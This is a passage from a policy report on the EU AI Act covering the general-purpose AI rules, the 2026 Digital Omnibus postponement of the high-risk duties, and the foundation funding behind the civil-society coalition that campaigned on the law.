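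Parliament had also accepted a filter, but its version required providers to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. Parliament's own legal service criticised the filter in October 2023 for creating legal uncertainty. The final law has no such advance check. The provider documents its reasons, registers the system in the EU database and hands over the documentation if an authority asks. Authorities can reclassify the system later and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. They can only do so if someone notices the system, so the register matters most for systems that providers have declared not to be high-risk.

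### General-purpose AI after ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which left a gap for models that had no specific purpose. The Council started to fill this gap before most of the public had heard of such models. Its December 2022 position would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position on the Act in December 2022. Within months, general-purpose AI became one of the most contested subjects in the negotiations. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would give developers of what it called foundation models duties covering risks, data quality, documentation and energy use. Developers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on.

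Access Now and ICCL helped draft the July 2023 statement in which the coalition took up general-purpose AI. But the subject accounted for only one of the statement's 18 demands, and the coalition's April 2024 assessment discussed general-purpose models only in connection with energy.

Other groups gave general-purpose AI more attention. The Future of Life Institute had argued since 2021 that the law should cover it. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published an appeal with more than 50 experts and institutions against exempting general-purpose systems. Authors' and artists' associations campaigned for disclosure of training data.

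In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked the binding rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI, because risk arises when someone applies a model to a task. They also feared that duties on models would hold back European start-ups such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with far larger American companies. Parliament's negotiators rejected purely voluntary rules. Much like the coalition, they argued that a flaw in one model spreads to every product that contains it, and that companies further down the supply chain cannot repair it.

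### Articles 51 to 56

The December 2023 compromise has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, providers of all such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

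The second tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities and reach could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 presumes such a risk if the provider used more than 10^25 calculations, or floating-point operations, to train the model. A common estimate of this number is six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numerical values) times the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold with about 17 trillion tokens:

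6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

The threshold is about 30 times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure in advance what a model will be able to do. But computation is a crude measure, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of it. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

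Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and attack. In late 2023 probably only one or two models exceeded the threshold, but dozens have since. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to comply. The three governments therefore got the codes they wanted, but these are backed by legal duties and fines.

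The final law's first tier of rules for general-purpose AI models includes energy reporting, which AlgorithmWatch had pursued for the coalition. Providers must document their models' known or estimated energy consumption, though the open-source exemption applies. They must give the figure to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it, a modest gain for a group that had wanted to end corporate secrecy about AI's environmental costs. In the April 2024 assessment, the coalition called the new reporting standards a "crucial first step" but noted that they left out water and minerals.

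### Rules in force since August 2025

The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine providers until August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed it, but Meta refused.

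Following the code doesn't guarantee that a provider complies with the law. Only harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write, create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's research service.

In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), a report for the European AI & Society Fund, ECNL had warned civil society that industry would use the drafting of guidelines and standards to weaken the rules unless public-interest groups took part.

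### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the standards for them were not ready. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission extended its deadline for the standards from April to August 2025, and the standards organisations missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone these duties and simplify others. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

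| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as welfare, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers Article 27, so the city in the example could start scoring claimants in early 2027 without a fundamental-rights impact assessment, though the law would still require a data-protection one. The omnibus also confirms a grace period for older systems. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027.

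Registration was the clearest success for those who wanted to keep the existing safeguards. The Commission had proposed that providers who use the filter should no longer have to register their systems, which could have left outsiders unaware of a company's decision to use it. According to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council both restored the duty but reduced the information that providers must enter. The coalition had pointed to this safeguard in 2024, but because both institutions supported keeping it, it is hard to say how much the groups contributed.

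Another change lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AI Act previously allowed only providers to do this, so the change may help the city test its fraud score. The omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as policing, border control and banking (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

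ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview from a research project, reports that some civil-society organisations saw the omnibus as a retreat from hard-won rights. It also describes lobbying by large technology companies for more time and simpler rules, and cites Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who argued that too much regulation was impeding industrial uses of AI. The civil-society organisations did not prevent the delay, and they are still fighting a separate omnibus on data protection and privacy. A broad coalition appealed against that omnibus in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

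Industry did not get all it wanted either. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, called in *AI omnibus* (2026) for the EU to handle AI in regulated products through each sector's own rules, arguing that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws for one product. Lawmakers made this change for machinery. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission may lift particular duties only where the sector's rules already offer equivalent protection.

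The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that these changes are more cosmetic than real. In her view, the AI Act still overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, so the EU has only gained time. The Act's text supports her at least on the main point, since the requirements for welfare, hiring and policing systems remain largely the same and start sixteen months later. The protections the coalition obtained in 2024 are therefore mostly still in the law, but the people these systems assess cannot yet rely on them.

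## Who paid for the campaign, and how much came from Luminate?

Several private foundations financed the campaign's leading groups, mostly through grants the groups could spend on any of their work. Luminate announced $550,000 for EDRi in 2019 and gave Access Now about $2.5 million between 2020 and 2024. It also paid into the pooled fund that supported AlgorithmWatch and others. None of its recorded grants to EDRi or Access Now was specifically for the AI Act, so it is impossible to say how much of Luminate's money the campaign used.

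### Luminate's direct grants

Luminate awarded EDRi $550,000 before the AI Act was proposed. Ahmed (2019) announced the grant on Luminate's behalf in *Protecting our rights in the digital environment*, describing it as core support over two years. She pointed to EDRi's new leadership, its planned strategy for 2020 to 2024 and its part in getting the EU's data-protection law passed, but did not mention AI. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists the same sum for 2019, which is almost certainly the same grant.

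Luminate kept supporting EDRi after those two years, but the purpose changed. Luminate's US tax filing for 2021 lists two payments for EDRi's general mission of challenging governments and companies that abuse their power. The filing for 2022 has another general payment, for defending rights and freedoms online, along with a commitment to a programme for "decolonising" the digital-rights field. In 2023, the year of the trilogues, both of the EDRi entries in Luminate's filing were for that programme. One of them was worth $400,000, according to Granted AI, a grants directory. (The directory confuses the foundation with an accelerator for optics start-ups, but the purpose it gives for the EDRi grant matches the filing.)

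EDRi ran the decolonising programme with the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights. According to the fund's *Annual Report 2023*, the partners finished designing the programme that year and presented the result in Brussels in October. The programme may have brought new organisations into digital-rights work, but it was not a campaign on the AI Act.

Access Now received much more. Grantable's *Access Now*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, shows eight Luminate grants worth $2,512,500, including $550,000 in 2023 and $450,000 in 2024. Both were for the digital rights of users at risk around the world. Access Now also runs an emergency helpline for activists and a large annual conference, RightsCon, so EU legislation was only part of its work. One grant in Luminate's database paid for work with Observacom on content moderation in Argentina.

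AlgorithmWatch's documented link to Luminate is indirect. It received a grant from the pooled fund, and Luminate was one of the fund's donors. AlgorithmWatch does not appear in its alphabetical place in Luminate's filings for 2021, 2022 or 2023. A direct grant is still possible, because these filings cover only the Luminate Foundation, a US body, and Luminate also operates as Luminate Strategic Initiatives.

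Luminate also funded groups outside the coalition's core that took part in the AI Act debate. Its database lists support for the AI Now Institute, which published the April 2023 appeal against exempting general-purpose AI. In 2021 Luminate funded Amnesty International's work against surveillance-based business models, and Amnesty later helped draft the coalition's appeal to the Parliament.

### The pooled fund

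The European AI Fund, later renamed the European AI & Society Fund, was more directly connected to the campaign because it paid specifically for work on AI. Seven foundations, including Luminate, backed it at its launch in September 2020. The European AI Fund (2020) said it wanted to strengthen civil society's expertise on AI and bring in groups that had not worked on the subject.

The fund raised the budget of its first open call from €1 million to €1.55 million because it considered the work urgent, according to the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*. Sixteen organisations shared the money over 12 to 18 months. The average grant was just under €97,000, perhaps enough to employ one person and cover some other costs.

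At least seven of the sixteen helped draft the coalition's statements or issue papers: Access Now, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon, PICUM, ICCL and the consumer group ANEC. The others included patients' organisations, environmentalists and a sex workers' alliance. The fund held another open call in 2022.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) describes how its first group of grantees used the money. ICCL hired a technology fellow to give legislators technical advice that they otherwise got mainly from industry. The European Network Against Racism hired an AI advocacy officer, and the Polish organisation Moje Państwo hired an AI analyst. EDRi and Access Now said paying for coordination had been important. The fund also made smaller "joint learning" grants, which paid for webinars and for meetings where groups planned their advocacy on the AI Act.

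It is unclear how much of this came from Luminate, because the announcement of the first grants listed ten donors but not their shares. If all ten had contributed equally, Luminate would have provided €155,000 of the €1.55 million, or about €9,700 of an average grant. The real contributions were probably unequal, but any one donor may have provided only a small part of a single grant.

Luminate's best-documented contribution to the European AI & Society Fund came too late for the negotiations. The fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* is undated, but it describes the AI Act as an achievement of the EU's previous five-year mandate and says that a new political cycle is beginning, so it probably dates from the second half of 2024, after the European elections in June. The money was meant to help civil society use the new laws, so it should not count towards the cost of getting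 the AI Act passed.

### Ford, Open Society and the other donors

The Ford Foundation gave EDRi $250,000 in general support from March 2021 to May 2022 and another $302,000 for the following 15 months. Together, they almost exactly equalled Luminate's 2019 grant, but they covered most of the period in which the Parliament and the Council were working on the law. Ford also supported Access Now and the pooled fund. Two other American foundations made large grants later. The MacArthur Foundation's *European Digital Rights* lists $600,000 for EDRi, and the Mott Foundation's *European AI Fund* lists $400,000 for the pooled fund.

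| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | EDRi | $250,000 | March 2021 to May 2022 |
| Ford Foundation | EDRi | $302,000 | June 2022 to August 2023 |
| Ford Foundation | Access Now | $502,500 | June 2022 to May 2024 |
| Ford Foundation | Pooled fund | $350,000 | March 2023 to February 2025 |
| Ford Foundation | EDRi | $1,500,000 | January 2024 to December 2028 |
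| MacArthur Foundation | EDRi | $600,000 | Three years from 2024 |
| Mott Foundation | Pooled fund | $400,000 | January 2025 to December 2027 |
| Ford Foundation | Pooled fund | $450,000 | June 2025 to May 2028 |

Open Society, the network of foundations set up by George Soros, was Access Now's largest American donor. Two of its bodies gave about $4.5 million between 2020 and 2024, nearly a third of the $13.9 million that Grantable found for 2020 to 2025. Luminate came second with about 18 per cent. Its share of Access Now's whole income was probably smaller, because US filings leave out governments and most European donors. Open Society and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, both supported the pooled fund from the start. German ministries have funded some of AlgorithmWatch's projects.

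Adding up these grants would not give the cost of the campaign, because most of the money was core support. If an EDRi adviser spent half her week on the AI Act and half on the proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material, her salary would come from an account that pools Luminate's grant, Ford's grant and members' fees. EDRi could use timesheets to work out what the AI Act work cost, but not whose money paid for it.

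Restricting a grant to one project doesn't fully prevent it from supporting other work. If Luminate pays for the decolonising programme, EDRi can move money it might have spent there to its work on AI.

US tax law gives private foundations a reason to prefer core support. They owe tax on grants earmarked for lobbying, but a charity may spend core support on lobbying within legal limits. A foundation that wants to help an organisation influence legislation is therefore less likely to owe the tax if it lets the organisation choose its own activities.

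The companies on the other side had far more money. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, estimated the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. The 2021 figure is more than 60 times the pooled fund's entire first call. The comparison is rough, since the industry figures cover all digital legislation and the civil-society groups had other income. Companies also disagreed with one another about parts of the AI Act, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain.

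The difference affected how the groups spent their time. Several grantees told the European AI & Society Fund that responding to industry lobbying had disrupted their planned work. Health Action International, for example, organised a webinar to answer medical technology makers' argument that the AI Act could delay access to life-saving products.

### The fund's impact report

The fund's October 2023 report is the fullest account of what its money achieved, but it comes from organisations with an interest in showing success. The sixteen grantees reported on their own work in April 2023, and the fund summarised their reports. The grantees depended on the fund for renewals, and the fund needed to persuade its own donors to continue. The fund argued that its results showed how "a relatively small amount of funding can create substantive change".

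The report's main claim is that the Parliament adopted many of the grantees' positions in June 2023, including the bans on live facial recognition and predictive policing. That is true of the Parliament's text, but the fund published the report two months before the trilogue deal weakened both bans. A donor who read it as an account of the final law would have considerably overestimated the results.

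Even the Parliament's agreement with the groups does not prove that they caused its position. EDRi told the fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". This is hard to accept for facial recognition, since the EU's data-protection authorities had called for a ban before the coalition's first joint statement. The fund also credited ICCL with advocating rules for general-purpose AI, but the Council had already included them in its position.

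Other claims in the report are more specific and therefore more convincing. ICCL found technical errors in the Commission's draft request to the European standards organisations, and the Commission corrected them. The errors concerned how to measure a system's performance, and the wrong measure could have let a dangerous system pass. The fund says no other organisation had raised the errors. If that is right, ICCL very probably caused the change.

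There is also some outside evidence that the facial-recognition campaigns played a role. The fund reported that Brando Benifei, the Parliament's co-rapporteur, had acknowledged their role at public events. He was in a good position to know, but politicians have reasons to be generous to their allies, and the fund is the source for his remarks.

The report is better evidence of how the money changed the coalition. Technology companies had argued that emotion recognition could help autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, which doubted that the technology was needed or could work. The coalition then included the autistic people's comments in its position.

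A more reliable study of influence would trace individual passages from the groups' papers through the amendments to the final text, and include interviews with officials from all three institutions. It would also have to cover failed demands. The impact report mentions some failures, such as the refusal to ban the use of certain technologies against migrants, but lists many more successes.

### Dependence on a few foundations

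EDRi's funding is less diverse than its number of donors suggests. EDRi's *Funding* lists 14 foundations and funds for 2025, including Luminate, Ford, Open Society, Mercator and the European AI & Society Fund. The first four have also contributed to the Fund. If one of them lost interest in AI policy, EDRi could lose both a direct grant and part of its grant from the Fund.

In 2023, several grantees were already telling the European AI & Society Fund about growing financial instability in the digital-rights field. They feared that established organisations might not survive as new ones began competing for grants. One grantee had received half of what it asked for and cut its plans accordingly.

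The assets of Luminate's US foundation fell from $59.7 million at the end of 2022 to $11.0 million at the end of 2024, according to Grantable's *Luminate Foundation Inc*. In 2024 it distributed $22.5 million but took in less than $1 million. It cannot keep distributing money at that rate unless the Omidyars add more, though they could also give through other parts of Luminate.

Critics may also worry that foundations decide which causes civil society takes up, and there is some evidence for this. Health Action International said it learned at meetings with other grantees how important the AI Act was, and then built an advocacy programme around it. Without the fund, the organisation, which works on access to medicines, might not have worked on the Act.

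EDRi was already running Reclaim Your Face when the fund's first grantees started their projects in 2021, which suggests that foundations did not simply invent the demands. The fund also let grantees change their plans when their priorities or the political agenda changed. Core support is harder to trace, but it gives an organisation even more freedom, which is a good argument for it. The foundations probably had more influence over which groups could afford to take part than over what those groups asked for.

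EDRi formally limits corporate donations to 30 per cent of its annual budget in total, and a single donation may not exceed 7.5 per cent of the previous year's income. Its corporate donors in 2025 included Mozilla, DuckDuckGo, NordVPN and Vodafone Germany. The limits are sensible because some of these companies sell privacy products and may profit from the privacy protections that EDRi promotes.

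EDRi limits corporate donations but describes no similar limit for foundations, and corporate and philanthropic money are not always clearly distinct. The Luminate Foundation's revenue in 2022 was $34.9 million, almost all of it from selling shares in eBay and PayPal, according to its tax filing. An organisation that limits corporate donations can still depend on a fortune made in technology, though this does not mean that either company influenced the grants.

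### Funding since 2024

After the AI Act passed, the donors turned to enforcement. The European AI & Society Fund announced Making Regulation Work, a €4 million programme to help groups test the new laws, seek redress for people harmed by AI and identify gaps. The fund aimed to bring at least €10 million more into the field by 2025, and it raised that sum from 18 partners in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

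The European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* describes a new round of two-year grants made in January 2026. EDRi received €120,000 to monitor how member states enforce the AI Act, bring complaints and lawsuits, and continue the #ProtectNotSurveil campaign on migration. ICCL's enforcement unit received €200,000 to work with regulators and investigate how Irish public bodies buy and use AI. ANEC received €118,800 for its work on technical standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, received €80,000, partly to study the effects of the EU's omnibus proposals.

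The work has therefore become more legal and technical, and €60,000 a year is not much to fund it. A complaint about a welfare algorithm, for example, requires someone who can obtain documents from the authority, understand the system and follow the case for years.

Luminate still supports EDRi, which named it among its funders in 2025, but its recent European grants focus more on the power of large platforms than on the AI Act. In the Netherlands it funds a project on platform harms that includes Bits of Freedom as a partner. It also supports Equinox, a racial-justice organisation that is adding digital rights to its work, and Weaving Liberation, which continues the decolonising programme. Its largest disclosed grant in this area, $1,156,000 to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 in 2024, is for a worldwide project on competition in digital markets.

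Luminate also helped pay for the Tech & Society Summit in Brussels in October 2024, where 41 non-profit organisations met European policymakers. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the summit as an EDRi project. Luminate's main documented contribution to AI work in Europe since the law passed is the $1 million it gave to the pooled fund, which decides who receives the money.
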